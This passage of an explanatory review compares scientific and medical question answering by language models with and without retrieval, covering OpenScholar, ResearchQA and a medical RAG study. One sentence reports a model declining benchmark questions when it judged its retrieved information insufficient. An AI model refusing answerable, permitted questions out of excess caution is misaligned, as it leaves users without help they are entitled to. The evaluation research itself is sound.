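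The rubrics may favour models without retrieval. Singh and colleagues found that, for over 30% of the questions, annotators asked for background that a direct answer wouldn't need. Language models are good at producing such background from memory. Singh and colleagues' system originally wrote only from quotes it had retrieved, and when the search found little of relevance, it discussed those quotes instead of answering the question. They changed it to open with a background section and, when the search found too little, to write from memory and label that text.

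AI answers also influenced the rubrics. After drafting their lists, annotators read responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Perplexity Pro and an unpublished RAG prototype, then spent another 20 to 50 minutes revising. The instructions allowed them to copy supporting quotes from those responses. Reading the responses could have led annotators to add points that AI systems tend to make and that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. This effect was limited because they wrote their first drafts without AI help. It also probably didn't favour OpenScholar in particular, since GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro were among the systems it was compared with.

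The benchmark's successor, ScholarQA-CS2, relies far more on AI answers. A judge model builds each rubric from the answers of the systems under test (*AstaBench*, 2025), so the rubric is likely to omit any point that every system misses. However, ScholarQA-CS2 fixes the other problem by scoring coverage and citations separately before averaging them.

OpenScholar's answers were far from complete. Their rubric coverage was 49.3%, or about half of the available credit for content. On the 42 questions that Weiss and colleagues used, OpenScholar earned 58% of the credit when only must-have items were counted. This is close to the share of core sub-questions that the commercial answer engines covered in 2024, although the questions and scoring were different, and OpenScholar had no 300-word limit.

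The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated. Turner (2026), in *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, objects that the Nature paper tested OpenScholar only against models that have since been retired, and that nobody knows whether its advantage holds against newer ones. Scores from Singh and colleagues already gave reason for doubt in 2025. GPT-4.1 without retrieval beat OpenScholar-GPT-4o by 14 points on rubric coverage and by almost 3 on the total, even though the total includes credit for citations. Much of that gap may come from the newer model, since OpenScholar was still running on GPT-4o, but the result does show that a better model can matter more than adding retrieval to an older one.

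### Invented citations and unsupported ones

The evidence on invented citations is much clearer. Asai and colleagues asked models without retrieval to list the titles of papers they had used, then checked whether those papers existed. In computer science, GPT-4o listed an average of 5.7 papers per answer, of which 4.5 (79%) did not exist. In biomedicine, 5.0 out of 5.2 (95%) did not exist. The abstract gives a range with a maximum of 90%, slightly below the preprint's detailed figure for biomedicine. Llama 3.1 8B invented 92% of its papers in computer science and 98% in biomedicine.

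OpenScholar-8B invented no papers in either field because it is designed to cite passages that its search retrieves from real papers. But a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it.

To measure support, the researchers combined citation precision and recall into a single figure, citation F1:

citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the computer science questions, GPT-4o's citation F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.1 out of 100 without retrieval, 31.1 with conventional RAG and 39.5 in OpenScholar. OpenScholar-8B scored 47.9, about the same as PaperQA2's 48.0. The test was somewhat harder for models without retrieval, because the researchers checked their citations only against abstracts. But GPT-4o could not have scored well anyway, because four out of five of the papers it cited did not exist.

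The abstract describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as "on par with human experts". On the 108 questions with expert answers, the preprint gives these figures:

| Out of 100 | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 38.0 | 37.1 |

OpenScholar-8B matched the experts on the citation test, but more than half of the experts' own citations failed it. The test was probably too strict, since scientists who spent an hour on each answer are unlikely to have cited so badly. A small judge model checked each sentence separately, and Asai and colleagues found that sentences without a citation were often supported by one in a neighbouring sentence. Equal scores on this test are therefore only weak evidence that the system's citations are as good as an expert's.

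Experts who read the answers also noted that some of the papers OpenScholar cited were outdated or less relevant than the leading work in the field, which this test can't detect. The developers acknowledge this and add that answers, especially those from the 8B version, can contain factual errors or unsupported statements.

Models without retrieval may have improved since the study. The figures of 78% to 90% are for a 2024 model that had to recall references from memory. Turner's impression is that the leading models of spring 2026 invent far fewer citations than GPT-4o did, but this is based on personal experience, not measurement.

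### What the experts preferred

For the comparison with experts, 12 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote and answered the 108 questions. They could use ordinary search engines but no AI tools, and they took an average of 57 minutes per answer. Those 12 and four other scientists then compared the expert answers with answers from AI systems. One to three people judged each pair of answers, and nobody judged answers to their own questions.

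| Compared with the expert's answer | AI answer preferred | Tie | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |

Without retrieval, GPT-4o lost to the experts more often than it won, but the same model inside OpenScholar won three times as often as it lost. The judges rated 80% of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers as useful, compared with 70% of GPT-4o's.

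OpenScholar-8B beat the experts mainly on coverage, which the judges rated 0.7 points higher on a scale of 1 to 5. They rated its organization 0.3 points lower than the experts' and its relevance 0.4 points lower. The researchers also read 59 of the judges' written explanations. Of these, 29% mentioned coverage, 23% relevance, 12% organization and 9% citations.

Length could explain part of this, since OpenScholar's answers are much longer than the experts'. According to Times Higher Education, the average lengths in the Nature paper are 706 and 1,447 words for the two OpenScholar versions and 424 for the experts. In the preprint, the averages are 579 words for OpenScholar-8B, 716 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o and 290 for the experts.

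To test whether judges simply rewarded length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to 50 of the questions, to an average of 333 words. Judges preferred the short versions to the experts' answers or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length versions. This is good evidence that length alone didn't explain the judges' preference, although the test covered fewer than half of the questions. The researchers did not repeat it with OpenScholar-8B, whose lead over the experts was smaller and depended more on coverage.

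The results are weaker evidence that the answers were correct. Judges spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to check many citations. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to factual accuracy.

One of their published examples shows how this can happen. The question was whether microcapsules can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain. The expert reported that particles of 10 to 100 nanometres work best for carrying drugs across it. OpenScholar-GPT-4o wrote that capsules of 100 to 200 micrometres, at least a thousand times larger, can "effectively bypass" the barrier. It cited a paper on delivering gene products to the rodent brain, but such products can reach the brain without crossing the barrier. The judge gave this answer full marks for relevance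 and coverage, and preferred it to the expert's because it listed several kinds of microcapsule that might get across.

In another example, a judge gave OpenScholar-8B's list of papers on synthetic data 4 out of 5 for coverage and the expert's answer 2, even though the list included the same paper twice.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on OpenScholar, studied how far such preferences can be trusted in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They asked five experts to rank long reports from six systems, three at a time. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, and two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time. Agreement was 68% in the OpenScholar study, but experts agree more easily when the systems differ more in quality.

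Preferences were also a poor guide to coverage. When experts judged reports on topics close to their own field, they preferred the report that a judge model scored higher for coverage in only 25% of pairs, and the correlation was zero. When the experts rated coverage itself, agreement with the judge model rose to 58%. In the earlier test, where core coverage predicted 78% of people's preferences, people compared answers to "why" and "how" questions rather than research reports. This may explain why the results differ, since long reports may all cover enough for other qualities to decide between them.

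Hwang and colleagues conclude that expert preferences are useful for ranking whole systems but not for judging individual answers or separate qualities such as coverage. If so, the OpenScholar study supports ranking the system above GPT-4o without retrieval, at least in the fields tested. Those fields excluded the social sciences and most of engineering. OpenScholar-8B also did less well on ResearchQA, the later benchmark from Yifei and colleagues, which covers 75 fields.

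## ResearchQA and the same models with and without retrieval

ResearchQA is the broadest of these tests of whether retrieval makes scientific answers more complete. In its main comparison, Yifei and colleagues tested four models with and without conventional RAG, and all four covered less of the rubric with it. The drop ranged from 0.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 8.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Search agents did better, and the best covered 75.3% of the rubric.

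The questions come from 75 fields, so a peculiarity of computer science cannot explain the result. But the result concerns only coverage, and the questions have fairly settled answers, which suits a model answering without retrieval.

### How a survey article becomes a question and a rubric

The 2024 test of answer engines relied on GPT-4's general knowledge for its sub-questions, and OpenScholar's developers had annotators write roughly 100 rubrics. Yifei and colleagues instead drew on survey articles, in which specialists review the research on a topic. This let them produce 21,400 questions and 160,000 rubric items without recruiting experts in every field.

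They searched 660 leading journals and conferences for titles containing phrases such as "a review", then used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to discard papers that were not literature reviews. This left 54,000 surveys. The same model then worked through individual sections that had at least three citations:

1. It broke the section into small questions and linked each one to the sentences that answer it.
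2. It wrote one larger question that needs at least three of those sentences to answer, along with a reference answer.
3. It rated the question from 1 to 10 for how well a reader could understand it without the survey, and again for how much experts' answers would vary. The researchers kept questions that scored at least 7 for clarity and at most 4 for variation.
4. It wrote one set of rubric items from the question and reference answer, and another from the question alone. It then merged the two sets, removed duplicates and kept up to eight items that it ranked as most important.

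About 61% of the final items came from the surveys. The other 39% came from what GPT-4.1 mini already knew.

One vascular medicine question is how beta-blockers and diuretics, two types of blood pressure drug, affect high blood pressure and obstructive sleep apnoea in people who have both. Obstructive sleep apnoea is a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The eight rubric items include whether the answer describes what diuretics do to blood pressure, covers taking the two drugs together, and cites a particular paper from 2000 that compared five drugs.

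GPT-4.1 mini also acts as the judge model and marks each item from 0 to 4. It marked the answer from Perplexity's deep research product, the best system in the study, as covering two items completely, three mostly, one barely and two not at all. If "mostly" counts as 3 and "barely" as 1, the coverage is

(4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ (4 × 8) = 18/32, or 56%

The answer got no marks for combined treatment or for the paper from 2000.

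Thirty-one PhD-level annotators checked samples of the questions and rubrics. They rated 96% of the questions as at least slightly likely to reflect what a researcher would want to know, and thought 87% of the rubric items deserved a sentence or more. However, they expected omitting an item to make an answer worse only about 70% of the time. Many items are therefore closer to useful extras than to core sub-questions, and an answer with 75% coverage may be missing little that matters. The annotators also came from only eight fields, a narrow range compared with the benchmark's, and 15 of them worked on natural language processing.

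### Coverage with and without retrieval

The test set has 50 questions from each field, or 3,750 in all. Yifei and colleagues asked every system for an answer of about 250 words with citations. For conventional RAG, they searched Google Scholar using the question and three related keywords, and retrieved up to 50 papers. They split these into passages of about 750 words and gave the model the 20 that best matched the question, about 15,000 words in total.

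They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with the web search tools that Google and Anthropic provide for them.

| Coverage | Without retrieval | Conventional RAG | Company's web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 59.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 60.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.4% | 64.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 62.5% | 69.2% |

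Each rubric has seven or eight items, so Gemini's fall of 8.9 points amounts to about two-thirds of an item per question. GPT-4.1's fall is close to the margin of error, but the other three models' falls are well outside it. The study groups its fields into seven domains, and conventional RAG lowered the coverage of all four models in every domain.

Each model wrote slightly more with conventional RAG than without it, so shorter answers don't explain the falls. Retrieval isn't always harmful. Claude gained almost 5 points with web search, although its answers also grew from 227 to 328 words. Gemini's coverage barely changed.

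The dedicated search agents had the highest coverage. Perplexity's deep research product reached 75.3%, and OpenAI's, running on the o4-mini model, reached 72.7%. The OpenAI figure is based on about a fifth of the questions because each answer cost more than a dollar.

OpenScholar-8B covered only 54.7%, even though its answers averaged 500 words, twice the requested length. When it also commented on and revised its own answers, it covered 58.7% in 789 words. This is a weak result for a system designed for scientific literature, but it is little evidence about retrieval, because OpenScholar-8B uses a much smaller model than most of its rivals, and Yifei and colleagues did not test that model without retrieval. For the 54.7% result, they also gave the system papers from Google Scholar instead of its own collection.

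The researchers also ran about 7,700 paired comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and an answer earned 4 points each time it was preferred, on top of its rubric scores. The answer with more points won. From the results, the researchers gave each system a rating like those used in chess, which predicts how often one system will beat another:

win rate of A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

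Gemini is rated 1,244 without retrieval and 945 with conventional RAG, so the version without retrieval should win about 85% of head-to-head comparisons. Qwen3 32B is rated 1,038 without retrieval and 1,011 with conventional RAG, so the version without retrieval should win only 54% of the time, even though its coverage is almost 6 points higher.

Gemini with web search shows the opposite pattern. It covered almost exactly as much as Gemini without retrieval, but its rating of 960 predicts that it would lose 84% of comparisons between the two. The judge model's choices evidently reflect something about those answers that the rubrics do not capture.

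### Why retrieval may lower coverage

Yifei and colleagues did not test why coverage fell. One likely reason is that coverage depends heavily on the quality of the search. In *DecomposeR*, Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026) had GPT-4.1 answer a subset of ResearchQA using search plans from different models. A plan specifies what to search for and how to combine the results. Coverage was 61.3% with plans from a small model trained only to imitate examples, and 69.4% with plans from the same model after further training that rewarded good plans.

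Without retrieval, GPT-4.1 scored 65.4% in the original study, which is between those two figures. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and procedures, but it suggests that retrieval can lower a model's score when the search is poor and raise it when the search is good. Conventional RAG searches only once, even if the results are poor. When a model writes from passages that address only part of a question, it may leave out points that it would otherwise have included.

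The test also put conventional RAG at a disadvantage. Yifei and colleagues removed the survey behind each question from the RAG system's search results so that the system couldn't copy the source of the rubric. They could not do the same for most search agents, and models without retrieval may have been trained on many of the surveys.

This probably had only a small effect on the agents' scores. Claude with web search cited the source survey in 30% of its answers. Those answers averaged 71.3% coverage, compared with 68.3% for the rest, which is still 4 points above Claude without retrieval. Perplexity's agent cited the survey in 21% of its answers and did slightly worse on those than on the others. But the researchers looked only for the survey's title in the reference list, so they would have missed a survey that an agent read but did not cite.

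The rubric items that GPT-4.1 mini wrote from its own knowledge may favour models without retrieval, because one language model is likely to produce the same points as another. This could account for some of the falls but probably not the largest. If conventional RAG had no effect on coverage of the survey-based items, coverage of the other 39% would have to drop by about 5 points to produce Claude's result, which is plausible, but by 23 points to produce Gemini's.

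ResearchQA's questions are also the kind on which a model's memory should be most dependable. Surveys mostly describe established research, and the filter removed questions on which experts' answers would vary widely. The annotators rated 93% of a sample as closed-ended or only partly open-ended. Yifei and colleagues also told systems to use only sources published before the survey, although about 30% of citations broke this rule, with little effect on coverage. A scientist who asks about a disputed finding, or about work published last month, has more to gain from a search than these results imply.

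Coverage also does not measure the main benefit that OpenScholar's developers found, which was real references instead of invented ones. About 8% of ResearchQA's items ask for a particular paper. The other items do not penalize an answer whose sources do not exist or do not support its claims. Gemini could therefore have scored 68.8% without retrieval while giving a reference list that a scientist could not use.

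### How accurately the judge model marked the answers

Experts and GPT-4.1 mini scored some of the same answers, and their averages differed by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 4, or about 3 percentage points of coverage. They agreed less well on individual items, with a correlation of 0.63. GPT-4.1 mini rated 26% of items as completely covered, compared with 12% for the experts. Average coverage is therefore fairly trustworthy, but counts of fully covered items are probably too high.

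All the answers in this check came from two conventional RAG systems that searched arXiv, a repository used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. The check therefore can't show whether GPT-4.1 mini marks answers with and without retrieval equally fairly, which the main comparison requires.

The marking can be generous, as one of the published answers shows. The question was how heat treatment affects wear in two metal coatings. Claude with conventional RAG wrote that heat treatment had "minimal impact on wear performance" for one coating, and named the other only in its opening sentence. GPT-4.1 mini still judged that the answer "mostly" stated that heat treatment improves wear resistance in both coatings, and gave it full marks for distinguishing the effects on the two. The answer's coverage, calculated as before, is 28/32, or 88%.

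### What the best system left incomplete

Yifei and colleagues sorted the rubric items by type and counted how many Perplexity's agent failed to cover completely.

| What the item asks for | Share of all items | Not completely covered |
|---|---|---|
| A citation to a particular paper | 8.3% | 89.3% |
| Limitations of a method or finding | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| A comparison | 14.2% | 51.9% |
| Examples | 11.2% | 46.8% |
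| A cause or an effect | 15.5% | 46.3% |
| Anything else | 48.1% | 43.6% |

The agent therefore completely covered only about half of the items. Its coverage score of 75.3% is higher because partly covered items earn partial credit. The share it covered completely would probably be even lower by the experts' stricter standard.

The citation figure overstates the problem, because several papers may support the same point and an answer that cites a different but equally good one gets little or no credit for the item. The figures for limitations and comparisons are more worrying for a scientist. To satisfy one limitation item, an answer must mention that a type of bowel scan can miss small or flat growths. An answer that leaves this out could mislead a doctor even if it describes the scan accurately and cites sound papers.

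### Differences between fields

Across the 18 systems in the study, coverage averaged 3.2 points higher in the physical sciences than in health, and 4.8 points higher than in the humanities. The humanities were among the two lowest-scoring domains for every system. These gaps are modest, but earlier benchmarks focused on computer science and engineering, where systems tend to do better than in health or the humanities.

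The benefit of searching varied more between domains. With web search, Claude's coverage changed as follows:

| Domain | Without retrieval | With web search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 62.9% | 69.5% | 6.6 |
| Life and earth sciences | 65.0% | 70.5% | 5.5 |
| Humanities | 59.9% | 64.7% | 4.9 |
| Social sciences | 63.3% | 68.1% | 4.8 |
| Physical sciences | 67.1% | 70.3% | 3.2 |
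| Economics | 66.2% | 67.1% | 1.0 |
| Engineering and computer science | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.9 |

The economics figures come from only 50 questions. The small gain in engineering and computer science is more reliable, and it matters because OpenScholar's main correctness test used only computer science questions. Models may already know that literature well because so much of it is free online. If so, tests in computer science could understate how much a good search helps in medicine or biology.

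### Longer answers and higher coverage

To see how much the 250-word guidance held systems back, Yifei and colleagues removed it for 225 questions, three from each field.

| System | Words, with and without guidance | Coverage, with and without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity deep research | 267 → 1,431 | 76.2% → 85.3% |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini) | 268 → 595 | 72.2% → 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, web search | 330 → 483 | 70.2% → 71.4% |
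| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without retrieval | 269 → 241 | 69.9% → 67.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, without retrieval | 220 → 177 | 66.8% → 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1, conventional RAG | 264 → 246 | 65.0% → 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, conventional RAG | 239 → 300 | 63.6% → 62.8% |

Perplexity's agent wrote more than five times as much and gained 9.1 points, or about two-thirds of an item per question. This gain is as large as the biggest difference between any model's scores with and without conventional RAG. The agent's lead over Gemini without retrieval grew from 6 points to 18, although neither system had changed. Writing more can therefore account for much of a search agent's apparent advantage.

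A coverage figure therefore means little unless the length of the answers is also reported. This also applies to comparisons between studies, such as the 2024 test of short answers from commercial engines and the later test of deep research reports with no length limit. Experts' answers in the OpenScholar study averaged about 290 words, so an expert's answer might well score lower on a ResearchQA rubric than a 1,431-word report.

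Extra length improves coverage only if it adds relevant content. Claude with conventional RAG wrote 25% more without the guidance but covered slightly less, and OpenScholar-8B had low coverage even at 789 words. Coverage also doesn't measure the reader's effort, which may include searching several pages for a point that a shorter answer would have put first.

### ResearchQA scores in 2026

Most of the highest scores published since the original study are just under 80%. The teams that reported them used different judge models, subsets of questions and answer lengths.

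| System | Coverage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.Credit, an 8B search agent | 79.8% | Zhu and colleagues |
| OpenAI deep research | 79.2% | Shao and colleagues |
| GPT-5 with OpenAI's search | 78.2% | Shao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with search tools | 78.0% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 with search tools | 76.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DR Tulu, an 8B search agent | 75.7% | Shao and colleagues |
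| GPT-5.6-luna with search tools | 73.2% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search tools | 72.9% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6 35B with conventional RAG | 59.1% | Zhu and colleagues |

In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search, and it got the top score. During training, they gave the model credit whenever a page it opened added new support for a rubric item. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained a similar agent on rubrics that they updated as it learned. They tested the OpenAI systems on only 100 questions each because of the cost, but Hussain and colleagues report almost the same score for OpenAI deep research on a larger subset (79.1%).

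None of these scores exceeds the 85.3% that Perplexity's agent reached in 2025 without the word guidance. Later papers list its score with the guidance, 75.3%, next to scores for systems that may have written much longer answers. Shao and colleagues asked the open agents they compared for full reports, and their score for OpenAI deep research is close to the 78.9% it reached in the original study without the guidance. DR Tulu's narrow lead over Perplexity is therefore not good evidence that DR Tulu gives more complete answers.

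Small differences between scores from different papers mean little. Qwen3-8B with conventional RAG scored 56.1% in Shao and colleagues' tests and 46.0% in Zhu and colleagues'. Changing the search tools can affect scores just as much. GPT-5 scored 78.2% with OpenAI's own search but 62.8% with the tools that Shao and colleagues built.

Comparisons within one paper are more informative, and they suggest that a model needs to learn how to use a search tool. When Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B their tools without extra training, it covered 48.1%. It reached 69.2% after learning from 1,505 examples of successful research, and 79.8% after the full training. Such training can work with little data. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained another 8B agent with a similar round of imitation, then with rubric-based training on about 1,000 examples,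 and it reached 73.7%.

Some of these gains may have little to do with searching. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, used science rubrics to train a 4B model, apparently without a search tool, and its ResearchQA coverage rose from 64.5% to 71.9%. A model trained this way can learn to mention the kinds of points rubrics usually contain, such as mechanisms, comparisons and limitations. That may make its answers more useful, but it may also raise scores without making the answers better informed. This could help explain how an 8B agent outscored much larger models that had the same search tools.

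ResearchQA can also penalize caution. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 66.0% in tests reported in *PaperGym* (2026), partly because it declined to answer some questions when it judged it had not retrieved enough information. Each refusal scored zero, whereas a guess could have earned credit for every item it mentioned.

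## Medical questions checked by experts at each stage

Yifei and colleagues found that retrieval can make answers less complete, but they did not trace where points were lost. Kim, Sohn and colleagues did this for medical questions in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Medical experts checked the passages that a conventional RAG system retrieved, the passages that the models cited, and the answers they wrote. Only about a fifth of the retrieved passages were relevant, and the models cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Their answers were slightly less accurate and complete with retrieval than without it.

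The researchers posted the study in November 2025 and later revised it, adding tests of newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An improved version of their RAG system helped seven of nine models, but the two strongest still did better without retrieval. However, most of the questions concern established medical knowledge, and some studies that tie their questions to a particular guideline or country report much larger benefits.

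### From 200 questions to 80,482 judgements

Half of the 200 questions came from patients who had asked for advice on an online consultation platform. The other half imitate the US medical licensing exam and describe a patient's history and symptoms in detail. Each question has a reference answer written by a medical expert.

The researchers measured completeness by counting the must-have statements that each answer covered. For the patient questions, an earlier project had marked those statements in the doctors' answers. For the exam questions, GPT-4o split the expert explanations into statements and chose the essential ones, so half of the list depends partly on a model's judgement. The full list has 1,924 must-have statements, nearly ten per question.

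The system searched PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, 18 medical textbooks and StatPearls, an educational reference for doctors. It retrieved passages with MedCPT, an encoder trained on PubMed search logs, and passed the top 16 to the model. MedCPT was the most common choice in the 29 medical RAG papers the researchers surveyed. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers.

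Eighteen medical experts made four kinds of judgement:

- Does this passage support this must-have statement? (30,784 judgements)
- Did this reference in the answer come from this passage? (26,032)
- Is this statement in the answer correct? (15,970)
- Does the answer contain this must-have statement? (7,696)

Nine of the experts handled the first two questions. The other nine, all medical residents or clinical fellows, judged the answers without knowing which system had written them.

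### Evidence lost between the search and the answer

The experts counted a passage as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partly. Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, or about three or four of the 16 per question, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. The search did worse on exam questions (15% relevant) than on patient questions (28%), which the researchers attribute to the amount of clinical detail in the exam questions.

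One passage can support several statements, so the retrieved passages together supported 40.7% of the must-have statements (33% in the paper's first version). The passages that GPT-4o cited supported 30.6%, and those that Llama cited supported 22.1%. The search therefore found no evidence for about 59 of every 100 must-have statements. Of the other 41, GPT-4o didn't cite the evidence for about 10, and Llama didn't cite it for about 19.

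Search was the larger problem for both models. Search and writing failures were more evenly balanced in the commercial answer engines that Xie and colleagues tested on common web questions.

GPT-4o cited an average of 4.9 sources per answer, including 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones. Llama cited 4.5, including 1.2 relevant passages and 1.6 irrelevant ones. The models showed some ability to pick out relevant passages, since just over 40% of the passages they cited were relevant, about twice the share among all 16 passages. The standard for relevance is also strict, because a passage that supports a useful background point counts as irrelevant if it supports no must-have statement.

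The remaining references, 10% of GPT-4o's and 38% of Llama's, came from the models' memory. The researchers searched for these sources online and could not find 13% of GPT-4o's or 77% of Llama's. About 29% of all Llama's references were therefore unverifiable, even though it had been given 16 real sources.

### Changes in accuracy and completeness

The first version of the paper reports how the answers changed when the models had retrieved passages:

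| Change with retrieval, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no factual errors | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that are correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

All eight figures fell, but most fell only slightly. The largest drop was in GPT-4o's error-free answers, from 68% to 62%, or 12 answers out of 200. A drop of 2.5 points is only five answers. The models also generated their answers with some randomness, so a second run could have given somewhat different results.

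The experts agreed only moderately on whether statements were correct (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This disagreement affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between answers, because the same expert judged all four answers to a question. The study provides good evidence that conventional RAG failed to improve these answers and weaker evidence that it made them worse.

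### Why models left out facts they knew

Without retrieval, GPT-4o covered about two-thirds of the must-have statements and Llama about half. The researchers grouped the statements by what happened to their evidence, then compared how often each model covered the same statements with and without retrieval.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o, without → with | Llama 3.1 8B, without → with |
|---|---|---|
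| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

When the search found no evidence for a statement, Llama's coverage fell by 6.5 points. The model seems to have used only what was in the passages, even though it still contained these facts. The models tested on ResearchQA may have done the same.

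Retrieval helped when the model received the evidence and cited it, but this happened too rarely to make up for the losses. When each change is weighted by its share of the must-have statements, Llama gained about 1.4 points from cited evidence and lost about 4 elsewhere, while GPT-4o gained about 1.1 and lost about 1.7. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from both versions of the paper.

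The difference between cited and uncited evidence is harder to interpret because a model that omits a fact would not normally cite a source for it. Some of the gain in the first row may reflect how the researchers sorted the statements. The last row doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the search.

Irrelevant passages also led to errors, especially in Llama, the smaller model. Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.5% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

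One patient asked, "What is the safest amount of Advil to take at one time?" GPT-4o with retrieval replied that 400 mg was the safest dose, probably because several of the retrieved studies used 400 mg as the standard adult dose of ibuprofen, the drug in Advil. But those studies had other purposes, such as checking whether two products deliver the drug equally well, and did not show that 400 mg was safer than a smaller dose. This error is harder to spot than one caused by an obviously unrelated source, because the passages were about the right drug.

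The search can also retrieve material on the wrong subject. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the search returned material about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name. Llama then described the fictional character and did not answer the medical question.

In another case, someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Without retrieval, both models said how long a person stays ill. With retrieval, they discussed the length of the flu season, probably because the retrieved passages described flu trends across the population.

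### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim and colleagues added two steps to the system without changing the search engine or retraining the models that write the answers:

1. Query reformulation: the model writes a provisional answer, and the system searches with that text instead of the original question. A provisional answer about poison ivy would mention a plant and a rash, which should steer the search away from comics and films.
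2. Evidence filtering: a second model reads each passage and removes those that lack the information needed. This filter is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained on the experts' relevance judgements.

On one set of exam questions, the filter accepted 13% of the passages found with the original questions and 32% of those found with the rewritten ones. The filter makes many mistakes. On questions held back from its training, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, and it discarded about a third of the relevant ones. GPT-4o, used as a filter without special training, did worse and discarded about two-thirds of the relevant passages.

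The researchers tested the improved system on 2,374 multiple-choice questions from five medical benchmarks, giving the models up to 32 passages instead of 16. Llama 8B gained 2.1 points from conventional RAG, 3.9 with the filter added, 4.8 with query reformulation added, and 6.6 with both. Llama 70B gained 2.4 points with query reformulation and 2.6 with both, so nearly all of its improvement came from reformulation.

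### Smaller gains for stronger models

The revised paper gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks for nine models, listed here from weakest to strongest without retrieval.

| Model | Without retrieval | Conventional RAG | Improved RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
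| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Conventional RAG lowered the scores of six of the nine models. The improved system beat conventional RAG for all nine, but its advantage over no retrieval shrank from 6.6 points for the weakest model to almost nothing for GPT-4o. The two strongest models scored about a point lower with the improved system than without retrieval.

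The pattern was similar on 1,278 clinical cases published in JAMA journals, where the model must give a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. The improved system raised Llama 8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, Llama 70B's by 3.5 and GPT-4o's by 2.0. GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval, 80.4% with conventional RAG and 84.4% with the improved system.

The simplest explanation is that a stronger model has already learned more of what the passages contain, so it gains less from them but can still be misled. Two features of the test may also have made retrieval look less useful for strong models. First, a small model filters the passages for the much more capable GPT-5.4, which might do better with a stronger filter. Second, some of the public exam questions may have been in the models' training data, which would raise their scores without retrieval.

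Another test used 2,019 private hospital records of dermatology consultations, so memorization is unlikely to have affected the results. With the improved system, Llama 8B's first diagnosis matched the hospital's in 54.7% of cases, up from about 44%, and Llama 70B's matched in 64.0%, up from about 59%. The hospital's data restrictions ruled out testing GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether strong models would also benefit on cases they have never seen.

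All of these accuracy tests ask for a choice between options or a diagnosis. A model can often get such a question right with one decisive fact, but an open-ended answer needs every essential fact. The main accuracy results therefore can't show how much of the lost coverage the improved system would restore. The researchers repeated the expert checks on written answers with the improved system, but on only 45 of the JAMA cases and with only Llama 8B.

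### Poor searches or poor use of evidence

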